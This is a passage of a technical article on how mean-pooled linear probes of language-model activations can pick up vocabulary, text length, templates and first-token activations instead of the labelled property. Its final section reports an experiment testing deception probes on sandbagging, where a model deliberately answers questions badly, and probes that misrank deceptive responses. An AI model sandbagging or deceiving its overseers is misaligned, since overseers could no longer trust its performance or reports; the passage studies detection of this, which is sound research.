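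Control accuracy also depends on how easily a probe can read the word's identity from the activations. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe is slightly worse at the real task (96.6) than on the first but more selective (31.4), and Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read there. Low selectivity is therefore ambiguous. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models and found a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for grammatical features such as tense, but close to zero for a word's dictionary form, despite high accuracy in early layers. They attribute that accuracy mostly to surface correlations. But a probe that can identify the word can solve both the dictionary-form task and its control, so we would expect low selectivity even if the layer represented the word perfectly.

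*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In the control, each word has only one tag, and the best strategy is pure memorisation. The control therefore differs from the real task in more than whether the labels are meaningful.

### Shuffled labels for pooled probes

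Whole texts seldom repeat, so a pooled probe has no dictionary of repeated inputs to memorise. The usual substitute is to shuffle the labels among the texts and retrain. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, shuffles the training labels and leaves the activations and test labels alone. With 500 texts in 4,096 dimensions, the retrained probe can still fit its training set perfectly, but its AUROC on new texts should be about 0.5. Comparing its training and test scores shows how much of the training success was memorisation.

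One shuffle gives a noisy baseline, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* repeats the entire procedure, including the choice of penalty, 200 times per layer and requires the real accuracy to beat the distribution of accuracies from the shuffles.

However, shuffling labels text by text can miss a leak. Near-duplicates then often have different labels, so recognising one no longer helps with the other, and the control falls to chance even if duplicates inflate the real score. Exposing the leak requires shuffling the test labels too and moving the labels of related texts as a block. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly moves each sequence's labels together when sequences have a label at every step. On a task with two equally common answers, control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes were almost perfect.

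### Why a confound passes the test

High selectivity against shuffled labels does not show that the activations encode the target property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, states that high selectivity does show this. Suppose every complaint in a dataset ends with an exclamation mark and no thank-you note does. A pooled probe that detects only exclamation marks has an AUROC of 1.0 on new texts. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the exclamation marks and to everything else, so the control falls to 0.5. Selectivity is then as high as it can be, although the probe has learned nothing about complaints. Because the control is always near 0.5 on a clean split, selectivity here is little more than the held-out AUROC minus 0.5 and adds no information to it. For example, sentiment probes on Google's Gemma models had high selectivity even though the words alone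 were enough to predict the sentiment.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a less visible confound. Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then trained probes on mean-pooled activations to tell the copies apart. For four of the five models, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 within the first three layers, and shuffling the labels reduced the score to about 0.5. But fine-tuning on any data leaves a trace in the activations, which probes detect with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00. Zolfaghari concludes that this trace is largely distinct from the difference between correct and incorrect training. Even so, the score for the probe's direction fell to near chance on paraphrases of the same questions.

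Shuffling labels can test for a confound if it preserves the confound's link to the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning, inserted into another run, will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffle labels only among activations from the same position. A probe that detects only position would do equally well on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. A researcher could run a similar test on pooled probes by shuffling labels only among texts with the same length or final punctuation mark, but would first have to recognise that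 property as a possible confound.

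## How an average records which words occurred

A pooled probe that succeeds on new texts has detected a real difference between the classes, and the simplest such difference is vocabulary. An average of activations records how often each token occurred in the text, and at layer 0 it records almost nothing else.

### The layer-0 average is a list of token frequencies

Because a token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, one can compute the layer-0 mean by multiplying each embedding by the token's share of the text and adding up the results:

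mean = sum over all tokens v in the vocabulary of f(v) · e(v)

Here e(v) is the embedding of token v and f(v) is its frequency, the number of times it occurs divided by the length of the text. With the embeddings as the columns of a matrix E, the mean is simply E times the list of frequencies. A linear probe on this mean has the score

w·mean + b = sum over all v of f(v) · [w·e(v)] + b

A linear probe on averaged token embeddings is a bag-of-tokens classifier, meaning a linear classifier on token frequencies. It gives token v the weight w·e(v), where w is the probe's weight vector and e(v) is the token's embedding. Its output does not depend on word order. This remains true in models such as GPT-2 that also add a position vector to each embedding at layer 0, because the average position vector depends only on the number of tokens.

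Every layer-0 probe on averaged activations is equivalent to a classifier on token frequencies, but not every frequency classifier is equivalent to such a probe. In Llama-3-8B, a frequency classifier has a separate weight for each of about 128,000 tokens. A layer-0 probe has only 4,096 weights, one per dimension, which combine with a token's embedding to give that token's weight. Tokens with similar embeddings must therefore get similar weights. This is a disadvantage when near-synonyms indicate different classes, but it helps with words missing from the training texts. If the training complaints contain "furious" but never "enraged", a frequency classifier has no information about "enraged", whereas the probe gives it a weight close to that of "furious".

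Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, show how well a probe can do using word frequencies alone. They had GPT-4o write pairs of short texts modelled on the same passage from an old book, one implying a concept such as ambition and one not. In one pair, Jake aims to reach a million followers this year, while Sarah needs the followers to see something. At layer 0 of Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token was right about 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. A probe on the average of the token activations at the same layer reached 87 percent, and the researchers compare it to a bag-of-words model. The texts in each pair shared a sentence structure, but their vocabulary evidently still differed.

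### A marker word at 2 and 4 percent

Suppose a word makes up 2 percent of the tokens in thank-you notes and 4 percent in complaints. The word is nearly useless for telling which kind of text a single token came from. If it scores 1 and every other token scores 0, a random complaint token scores higher than a random thank-you token in 3.9 percent of pairs, lower in 1.9 percent, and the same in the other 94.2 percent. Counting each tie as half a success gives an AUROC of 0.51.

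In texts of 1,000 tokens, assuming that each token is drawn independently, the marker word appears an average of 20 times in thank-you notes, with a variance of 19.6, and 40 times in complaints, with a variance of 38.4. The count in a random complaint minus the count in a random thank-you note has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of √58, or 7.6. This difference is positive with a probability of about Φ(20/7.6), so the AUROC is about 0.996.

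In texts of 100 tokens, the same word gives an AUROC of only 0.79, but a probe can combine evidence from many words. Ten such words together make up 20 percent of the tokens in one class and 40 percent in the other, and their combined frequency gives an AUROC of 0.999.

Words in real texts do not occur independently, since an unusual word that appears once in a text tends to appear again. With a correlation of just 0.01 between any two tokens of a text, 1,000 tokens are equivalent to about 91 independent ones, and the AUROC for a single marker word falls from 0.996 to about 0.79. Even so, two sets of texts by different authors, or from different prompts to a language model, probably differ in the frequency of dozens of words. A pooled probe can combine all of these differences, including any unrelated to the labelled property.

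### Why 4,096 dimensions are enough for a whole vocabulary

A layer-0 probe generally cannot give the marker word a weight of 1 and every other token a weight of exactly 0, because it has far fewer parameters than there are tokens in the vocabulary. It can come close even if the embeddings are random. Suppose each embedding has d coordinates, each set to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin toss, so that its length is 1. If the probe's direction w is the marker word's embedding, the marker word has a weight of 1 and every other token has a random weight of typical size 1/√d, which is 1/64 for 4,096 dimensions.

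These stray weights largely cancel. In a text where 100 other tokens each make up about 1 percent, their contributions add up to roughly 0.01 × √100 × 1/64, or 0.0016. The marker word's frequency differs between the classes by 0.02, which is more than ten times as large.

Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*. Compressed sensing is the study of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a much smaller number of weighted sums. A text's word counts are such a list, because even a long text uses only a small part of the vocabulary. If A is the matrix whose columns are the word vectors and x is the list of counts, the sum of the text's word vectors is Ax.

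Their proof relies on a condition called the restricted isometry property, which requires A to change lengths by very little:

(1 − ε)‖x‖ ≤ ‖Ax‖ ≤ (1 + ε)‖x‖

The condition has to hold only when x is the difference between the word counts of two texts. If it does, texts with clearly different counts cannot have nearly the same sum.

The full theorem also covers groups of neighbouring words. For plain sums of word vectors, it assumes that

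- no text is longer than T words, and all counts are divided by T;
- the coordinates of the word vectors are random, +1/√d or −1/√d;
- the m training texts are independent draws from the distribution on which the classifier will be judged;
- the classifier is a logistic regression with a suitable penalty on large weights.

Let u be the best linear classifier on the word counts themselves, meaning the one with the lowest expected logistic loss (the error measure that logistic regression minimises). With probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − 2δ), the classifier trained on the sums satisfies

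loss on sums ≤ loss of u on counts + O(‖u‖ · √(ε + log(1/δ)/m))

provided that the number of dimensions is at least of the order of

d ≈ (T/ε²) · log(V/γ)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and the formula leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The vocabulary enters only through its logarithm, so a vocabulary ten times as large needs only slightly more dimensions. Text length matters much more, since doubling T doubles the requirement.

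The proof starts from the fact that the weights of a logistic regression with this kind of penalty are always a weighted sum of its training examples. Its score for a new text therefore depends only on the inner products between that text's counts and those of the training texts. The restricted isometry property implies that these inner products are nearly the same after compression. The same weighted sum of compressed training texts therefore gives nearly the same scores, and training on the compressed texts finds a classifier that is about as good. The proof assumes only that the vectors of different words are nearly perpendicular, so the vectors can be random and need not reflect what the words mean.

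The theorem explains a tendency but does not guarantee that it holds in any particular model. For texts of 200 words and ε = 0.1, T/ε² is already 20,000, about five times the number of dimensions in Llama-3-8B. *Restricted Isometry Property under High Correlations* (Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson, 2019) also notes that checking the property for a given matrix is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every large matrix.

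Trained word vectors violate the condition, because similar words have similar vectors. Arora and colleagues nevertheless found that they preserve the word counts of real text better than random vectors do. When they reconstructed the words of film reviews from the sums of their vectors, vectors trained on Amazon reviews needed about half as many dimensions as random ones for near-perfect reconstruction. The trained vectors did worse than random ones on arbitrary collections of words. Arora and colleagues tentatively attribute the advantage on real text to how training arranges the vectors. One standard method recovers a text's words exactly if some flat boundary passes through the vectors of all those words and leaves every other word's vector on one side. Training puts the vectors of words that occur together close to each other, which should make such a boundary easier to find for real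 texts.

Arora and colleagues also compared classifiers on word counts with classifiers on sums of 1,600-dimensional trained vectors. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Input | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Single sentences from film reviews (SST) | Type of question (TREC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 88.3 | 80.7 | 86.8 |
| Sums of word vectors | 89.2 | 84.6 | 85.2 |

The sums do better on both sentiment tasks, although they contain no information about a text beyond its word counts. The researchers suggest that the advantage may come from training the vectors on a large collection of product reviews, which provides information about which words are similar. So a pooled probe that beats a word-count classifier by a few points may still be using only word counts.

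### What researchers found in averaged word vectors in 2016

The success of averages surprised researchers even before today's language models. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) studied what an average of word vectors reveals about a sentence. They trained word vectors of 100 to 1,000 dimensions on a million Wikipedia sentences. To compare the averages of these vectors with the output of an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word, they trained classifiers on 150,000 sentences to predict three simple properties from each.

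The first property was sentence length, divided into eight ranges from 5–8 words to 34–70 words. Always choosing the most common range is right 20 percent of the time. Probes were right 45 to 65 percent of the time with the averages, depending on the number of dimensions, and 82 to 87 percent with the LSTM. The researchers had not expected to be able to predict length from averages at all, since averaging divides by the length. To test whether the probes relied on words typical of long sentences, they replaced every word with a random one, but accuracy fell only slightly. They attribute the result mainly to the average vector becoming shorter as the number of words grows.

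To test word content, the classifier received the average and the vector of one word, and had to decide whether the word occurred in the sentence. Averages of 100 or 300 dimensions did far better than the LSTM. Accuracy fell steadily as sentences got longer, which fits the later theorem that longer texts need more dimensions. Accuracy also fell above 300 dimensions, which does not fit the theorem, because extra dimensions should preserve more information. Adi and colleagues trained new word vectors and new classifiers for each size, so this drop may come from the training rather than lost information.

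In the word-order task, the classifier received the average and two words from the sentence and had to say which came first. It was 70 percent accurate, although an average is the same for every order of the words, and 91 percent accurate with the 1,000-dimensional LSTM in place of the average. Two further experiments explain the 70 percent. When the classifier received only the two words, its accuracy was only about 3 points lower. When the researchers shuffled the words of every sentence, accuracy with the averages fell to chance on word order but did not change on length and content. The classifier had mostly learned which English words tend to come before others. Adi and colleagues suggest that the remaining 3 points may come from word-order habits that depend on which other words are present.

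These classifiers were small neural networks with one hidden layer, not linear probes. The word-content task requires the hidden layer because a linear classifier adds a score for the sentence to a score for the word, so it can't detect whether the two match. The results therefore show what information an average contains, but a linear probe may recover less of it.

### Order, negation and lucky guesses

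No bag-of-tokens classifier can distinguish two sentences that contain the same words in a different order. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) pairs the sentence "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake" with one in which the child looks at the spoon and holds the cupcake. Both contain the same words, so their layer-0 averages are identical and any probe on those averages must give them the same score.

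Negation is a problem even when the reviews contain different words. A linear classifier on word frequencies cannot rank "good" above "bad" and also rank "not bad" above "not good". The first ranking requires a higher weight for "good" than for "bad". The two negated reviews also differ only in that word, so the second ranking requires a higher weight for "bad". This limitation applies to both sums and averages.

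Classifying natural text seldom depends on word order. A reviewer who writes "not good" usually also uses other words that are more common in negative reviews, and these are often enough to get the label right. Experiments by Arora and colleagues suggest that ignoring word order loses little accuracy. When they added counts of neighbouring word pairs to the word counts, so that "not good" could have its own weight, accuracy rose from 88.3 to 90.0 percent on long film reviews and from 80.7 to 80.9 percent on single sentences. Distinguishing the two orders of each pair made almost no further difference. Pairs helped more with classifying questions by type, where accuracy rose from 86.8 to 90.0 percent.

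A high score on natural text is therefore weak evidence that a probe has access to word order or negation, even if the label is about one of them. The evidence is much stronger if the probe scores well on texts written so that word counts don't predict the label.

### What later layers add to the average

At deeper layers the average, like each single activation, is a sum of two parts:

mean at layer L = average embedding + average of what the layers added

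The first term is the bag of tokens from layer 0. The second term also contains word counts. In a network with feedforward parts but no attention, each token would still have a fixed vector at every layer, though no longer its embedding, so the average would still depend only on how often each token occurred. The probe's score could improve with depth because the new vectors might be easier to separate, even though the network never combined any two words.

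With attention, a token's activation varies with its context, but one can still split it into two parts:

activation = average activation of this token over many contexts + deviation in this context

At every layer, the first part depends only on the token's identity, so its average over a text records only which tokens occurred and how often. Information about word order or negation must come from the deviations. But the deviations can also carry information about word counts, because attention brings in vectors from earlier tokens.

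In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) measured how much a middle layer adds. They trained pooled probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to sort 4,000 short descriptions of situations into ten emotions, such as fear, gratitude and loneliness.

| Classifier | Held-out accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0 |
| Word counts, with less weight on common words | 54.6 |
| Pooled probe at layer 0 | 54.5 |
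| Pooled probe at layer 11 | 63.6 |

The layer-0 probe and the word-count classifier are almost equally accurate, as expected from the equivalence. Layer 11 adds 9 points, so layer 0 already provides about five-sixths of layer 11's advantage over guessing. The gain varied a lot between pairs of emotions. Accuracy in telling "furious" from "grateful" rose from 87.5 percent with word counts to 98.0 percent with activations, but for "afraid" and "terrified" word counts did slightly better, with 61.4 percent against 60.3 percent. The experiment does not show how much of the 9 points requires context and how much comes from better vectors for individual words.

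Abdelwahab and colleagues use long stories to argue that language models represent more than a bag of words. In their 32-sentence stories, only two sentences expressed ambition. A probe on the running average at layer 13 of Llama-3-8B did not respond to those sentences, while a probe on the latest token did. The averaged probe's failure doesn't support their conclusion, because averaging over a long story dilutes a concept the model has computed just as much as it dilutes a word count. The latest-token probe's success is better evidence. A last-token probe was close to chance at layer 0, so attention must have brought in information from earlier words. That information could still be partly a weighted average of those words' embeddings, which is a kind of bag of words.

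### How a token's identity fades with depth

How much of the original embedding is left in a deep layer depends on the measure used. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports that the cosine similarity between a token's activation and its embedding drops substantially by the middle layers. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) split the activations of GPT-2 Medium into the embedding and everything added later. The embedding's length stays at about 3.1, while the length of the added part grows from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23. The two parts point in partly opposite directions (cosine about −0.35), and Balogh suggests that context actively overwrites the token's identity.

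A rough calculation supports this, assuming the cosine is about the same at both layers. The activation's component along the embedding's direction would be 3.1 − 0.35 × 6.3 ≈ 0.9 at layer 1 and 3.1 − 0.35 × 9.7 ≈ −0.3 at layer 23. Little or nothing of the embedding would remain in its original direction by the last layers.

The network may still have stored the identity in another direction. Balogh's own results suggest one way word counts could survive such a change. In GPT-2 Medium, he replaced the feedforward part of a single layer with the best-fitting linear map. For layers 2 to 15, this raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, by only 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Averaging before or after a linear map gives the same result, as with a linear probe's scores. So to the extent that a feedforward part is linear, the average of its outputs is a linear transformation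 of the average of its inputs. Kasiviswanathan and Rudelson prove that sums of random word vectors still satisfy the restricted isometry property after a fixed linear map, as long as the map does not squeeze nearly everything into a few directions.

A trained probe can find a token's identity even when it is encoded in a different direction from the original embedding, which a direct comparison with that embedding would miss. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the exact token behind each activation in several Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle of the network, then partly recovered before falling again near the end.

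Li and Subramani tested a slightly easier task, naming a word's dictionary form. Their linear probes started at an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 and declined with depth, but less so in text-generating models with more than 5 billion parameters than in older models such as BERT. In the middle layers, probes on the full activation stayed at about 0.6 to 0.9, while probes on the attention output alone scored 0.2 to 0.4. One would expect this gap if a word's identity survives mainly because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it.

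The dip in the middle layers does little to stop a pooled probe from relying on vocabulary. The probe only needs a direction along which words typical of one class score slightly higher than the rest, which is easier than identifying each token out of the whole vocabulary. In the marker-word example, a cue with an AUROC of 0.51 on single tokens was enough.

Rizwan and colleagues also tested whole sentences, comparing each with a paraphrase in different words and with a "distractor" that used nearly the same words but had another meaning, such as the second sentence about the spoon and the cupcake. A model passed the test if the activations for the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor's. Mean-pooled activations failed many of these tests at every depth, though less often in the later layers. Even models trained specifically to represent the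 meaning of sentences had trouble when only an attribute or a relation changed.

So shared words still strongly influence where an average lies, long after the network has begun to combine them. But the test measures distance across all dimensions, while a probe uses only a single direction. The spoon and cupcake sentences could lie very close together and still differ consistently along a direction that represents what the child is holding.

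## How an average records length, format and position

Dividing by the number of tokens removes length from a pooled vector only if activations have the same average at every position, and in a language model they do not. A linear probe can therefore use the average to tell long texts from short ones, or one template from another, even if the two classes have the same vocabulary.

### Length in sums and means

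Suppose every activation is a shared vector μ plus noise that is independent from token to token and has standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. The sum of T activations then has mean T‖μ‖ and standard deviation σ√T along the direction of μ, where ‖μ‖ is the magnitude of μ. If ‖μ‖ is 10 and σ is 1, a text of 100 tokens scores about 1,000 along this direction, with a standard deviation of 10, and a text of 110 tokens scores about 1,100. A probe on sums can separate texts of these two lengths almost without error, whatever they are about.

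In the mean, the shared vector stays the same and the noise in each dimension shrinks to σ/√T. The expected squared length is

‖mean‖² = ‖μ‖² + σ²d/T

With 4,096 dimensions and the same values as before, the mean vector typically has a norm of 11.9 at 100 tokens and 11.0 at 200. A linear probe can't use this difference, because its expected score is w·μ + b at every text length. Only the spread of the scores changes, so two classes that differ only in text length would give an AUROC of 0.5. Adi and colleagues found that classifiers could read sentence length from averages because of this shrinkage, but their classifiers had a hidden layer and so were not linear.

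The situation changes if the researcher scales each pooled vector to unit length before training the probe. The component along μ becomes

‖μ‖ / √(‖μ‖² + σ²d/T)

which is 0.84 at 100 tokens and 0.91 at 200, with random variation well below 0.01. Scaling removes differences in the size of the vectors, but in doing so it makes text length linearly readable.

### The first token as a measure of length

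A linear probe can also read length from an unscaled mean if some token occurs exactly once in every text. Many models put the same start token in front of each text. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to. As Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, point out, its activation therefore depends only on which token it is, and a fixed start token has the same activation in every prompt. If h₁ is that activation and the other tokens average μ, then

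mean = μ + (h₁ − μ)/T + noise

The first token's contribution is a fixed vector divided by the length of the text, so a probe along its direction measures 1/T.

This contribution can be very large. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) measured the longest activation in each of sixteen 512-token passages in a Qwen model with about a billion parameters. Its average length over passages and layers was 11,854, nearly all of it in a single coordinate. The largest coordinate value was 17,536, at the first token in layer 8. In a version of the model with an extra gate on the attention output, the longest activation averaged only 146. But large first-token activations are common. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the start token's activation jumps to between a thousand and ten thousand times its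 previous length in six models from five families.

A first-token activation of 11,854 in one coordinate adds 119 to the mean of a 100-token text and 108 to that of a 110-token text. If the other tokens vary in that coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, their average varies by only about 1. A probe with a single non-zero weight could then tell the two lengths apart almost every time. Because the coordinate is so large, the weight can be tiny, so the usual penalty on large weights barely affects it. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation removes this advantage, but the mean still contains the information about length.

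Large activations can also make a probe worse. Kim and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the next token from single activations, and in layers 8 to 28 the probes did worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary. Standardising each dimension fixed most of this, so the probes did badly because such uneven values are hard to train on, not because the activations lacked the information.

The 1/T signal does not require a start token. Qwen3-4B has none, but Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that the first token's activation grows to hundreds or thousands of times the size of the others. The jump occurred at the same layer for inputs of about ten to more than a thousand tokens, and after it the activation had nearly the same size and direction whatever the input.

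The signal depends on the layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, layer 2 creates the large values and layer 31 cancels them. A probe in the middle of that model would detect them, but one at layer 0 or at the very end would miss them.

Deleting the start token from the model's input does not reliably remove the large activations. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-1B random tokens without a start token, and the first token still developed huge values. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the large activations vanish without the start token in three Gemma models but only shrink in the Gemma 3 models. Leaving the start token in the input and excluding the first position from the average is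 safer, because this removes the h₁/T term without changing the model's computation. A few later tokens may also have large activations, so it helps to plot activation length by position before choosing which positions to average.

Including a boundary token by mistake has distorted at least one published result. *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) originally included the start token for one model and the end token for another, according to its erratum. Excluding them raised the estimated number of dimensions that the activations occupy, but the overall pattern across layers remained.

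### Template tokens and early positions

Fixed template tokens, such as role markers or a standard opening sentence, work in the same way as the first token. If a text of T tokens has k template tokens with average activation t, and its other tokens have average activation c, then

mean = (k/T)·t + (1 − k/T)·c

Twenty template tokens make up 40 percent of the average in a 50-token text but 10 percent in a 200-token text. So even a template that is identical in both classes can reveal the label if one class has longer texts. If the classes have different templates, the probe can detect the template itself, most easily in short texts. A probe trained on short texts with this cue could then fail on long ones just because the template makes up less of the average.

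Position can have a similar effect. Ruscio and colleagues found that attention depends on a token's absolute position mainly within the first 25 tokens or so. If the activations of these early tokens differ on average from those of later ones, the early tokens act like a template that makes up half of a 50-token text and a twentieth of a 500-token text.

An average can also record length because the model itself computes it. *How Much is Left?* (2026) shows that a single linear layer can predict from a model's activations how many tokens of its output are still to come. In an answer of T tokens, that number falls from about T to 0, so its average is about T/2. A mean-pooled probe on the model's own answers could therefore infer their length from this signal, even without the first token or any template. The probe would then be detecting something the model computes, but not the property in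 the label.

### Cosine similarity between averages

Researchers often compare averaged activations with each other by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, argue that such comparisons partly measure text length. They start from the same model of a shared vector plus independent noise. The noise in two texts is unrelated, so the expected inner product of the two means is ‖μ‖², while their squared lengths are ‖μ‖² + σ²d/T₁ and ‖μ‖² + σ²d/T₂. Dividing gives

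expected cosine ≈ 1 / [√(1 + R/T₁) · √(1 + R/T₂)], with R = σ²d/‖μ‖²

R measures the noise in a single activation relative to the shared vector. The cosine rises with the length of either text, because the average of a longer text contains less noise.

Mitra and Kumar checked this on random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, with ‖μ‖ = 10 and σ = 1. In each of 200 pairs, one "text" had 100 tokens and the other between 100 and 333. The vectors had no content, but the cosine still varied with the ratio of the lengths. According to the formula, it should rise from 0.71 for two texts of 100 tokens to 0.79 when the second has 333.

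They then examined the claim that code models represent other programming languages in terms of Python. For 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, they measured how much more similar the other languages were to Python than to one another. The ratio of the shortest to the longest solution, in tokens, explained 52 to 75 percent of the variance in this "Python proximity" across four models. The depth of the code's syntax tree and the share of tokens in common added at most about one percentage point.

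The effect was weaker in translations. In Mistral-7B, the length ratio explained 23 percent of the variance in cosine similarity for 442 English–French sentence pairs and 33 percent for 428 English–German pairs. Mitra and Kumar recommend centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that compares matched tokens without averaging them first. Length explained less than 1 percent of the variance in CKA on the same translations, but CKA averaged 0.9997, so there was little variation to explain.

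### When length matters most

These regressions are good evidence that cosine similarity varies with length, but Mitra and Kumar's explanation conflicts with their own formula. They write that the effect of length grows with anisotropy, the tendency of activations to cluster around a shared direction. Under the formula, the expected cosine is 0 at every length if there is no shared direction (R is infinite), and close to 1 at every length if the shared direction dominates (R is close to 0). The effect is largest between these extremes, as the formula's values for two equally long texts show.

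| R | Cosine at 100 tokens | Cosine at 200 tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 41 | 0.709 | 0.830 | 0.121 |
| 141 | 0.415 | 0.586 | 0.172 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

The confusion seems to come from treating R as a measure of anisotropy, although R falls as the shared vector becomes stronger. The model assumes that R is far below 1, but the simulation has an R of 41. At that value, two single tokens would have an expected cosine of 1/(1 + R), or about 0.02, whereas Mitra and Kumar describe cosines above 0.5 as typical of real models. A cosine above 0.5 means an R below 1, and doubling the length from 100 to 200 tokens then raises the cosine between averages by at most 0.005. A shift this small can still explain most of the variance if the similarities barely differ otherwise.

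Measurements on real text fit the formula better than they fit the verbal claim. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words and compared three encoders, which are models that turn a text into a vector.

| Encoder | Cosine of random comments | Cosine at 10 words | Cosine at 150 words |
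|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.520 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| mpnet | 0.111 | between 0.125 and 0.151 at all lengths | no steady trend |

The increase was largest for BGE, the encoder with intermediate anisotropy. This comparison is only rough because the encoders differ in other ways and Liu and Shu describe mean pooling only for DeBERTa.

The DeBERTa figures also suggest that the noise in different tokens is not fully independent. If it were, R/T, which equals 1/cosine − 1 for two texts of equal length, should shrink 15-fold when comments become 15 times as long. It shrank only 3.2-fold, from 0.106 to 0.033. A correlation of about 0.03 between the noise of tokens in the same comment would account for the difference. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that changes of meaning within a text are a better predictor than length of how tightly pooled vectors crowd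 together.

Mitra and Kumar are also wrong that Python's shorter solutions inflate its similarity to other languages. By their formula, a shorter text lowers the cosine. With an R of 41, the expected cosine is 0.75 between a 100-token Python solution and a 150-token Java solution, and 0.79 between 150-token solutions in Java and Go. Consistent with the formula, their regression found higher Python proximity for problems where the solutions had more similar lengths. This length effect may therefore explain why Python proximity varies from problem to problem, but it can't explain why Python looked close to the other languages.

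A large first-token activation would have the opposite effect. It points the same way in every text and makes up more of a short average than of a long one, so it would make the averages of short texts more similar. Anyone comparing pooled vectors by cosine should know whether the average includes the first token before predicting the sign of the length effect.

Cosine similarity compares two texts, whereas a linear probe scores one text along a learned direction, so the cosine results do not show that mean-pooled probes depend on length. For unscaled averages, the noise mechanism provides no signal that a linear probe can use. The cosine results are relevant to probes that scale pooled vectors to unit length, including the cosine probe. Subtracting the average vector before scaling does not reliably remove the dependence on length. When Liu and Shu did this with DeBERTa, the cosine was 0.337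 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150.

### A fixed answer template and two deception probes

A 2026 experiment shows how strongly a probe's response to format can depend on the choice of tokens to average. The researcher had earlier trained mean-pooled probes to tell deceptive responses from honest ones in role-playing dialogues, then tested them on sandbagging, where a model deliberately answers questions badly. Across five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273, so the probes tended to rank deceptive responses below honest ones. Format was a plausible cause, because the role-playing responses were free dialogue, while the sandbagging responses answered multiple-choice questions in a tagged format.

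The researcher replaced each of 912 sandbagging responses with the sentence "After considering the question, my answer is", followed by the original choice. The original responses came from a dataset by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct processed them but did not generate them. The researcher trained two logistic regression probes on the same 287 role-playing responses, using activations from about a quarter of the way through the model. One probe used the average over the whole response, and the other used the average over its last four tokens.

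| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original response | AUROC, fixed template | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95 percent interval of 0.350 to 0.448. The researcher chose the four-token window on a different Llama model, then settled on this comparison before analysing this model. After the researcher corrected an error in how the code split the training dialogues, the difference was 0.395.

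The same rewriting moved the AUROC in opposite directions, but the experiment doesn't show that format caused the original reversal. Each pooling rule had its own probe, so changing the rule changed both the tokens and the learned direction. The template also removed the reasoning that determined each response's label, and most differences in length and wording. Making the responses so similar would tend to move an AUROC of 0.221 closer to 0.5, whatever had lowered it. In exploratory tests, deleting only the format tags had not meaningfully helped, and on Gemma-2-9B the template barely changed the whole-response AUROC.

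The researcher lists other limits. The study used one template and one confirmation model, and its interval doesn't include the variation from retraining the probes. The probes may also have relied on which dataset a question came from, which is enough on its own for an AUROC of 0.946. Averaging the last four tokens doesn't rule this out, because those tokens can attend to the question. However, the changes went in the same directions within each dataset.

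Response length may have affected the result through the preprocessing, which subtracted the average training vector from each pooled vector and then scaled each one to unit norm. If sandbagging responses differ on average from role-playing ones, this scaling places longer responses closer to the direction of that difference. The researcher did not test length separately.

### Controlling for length

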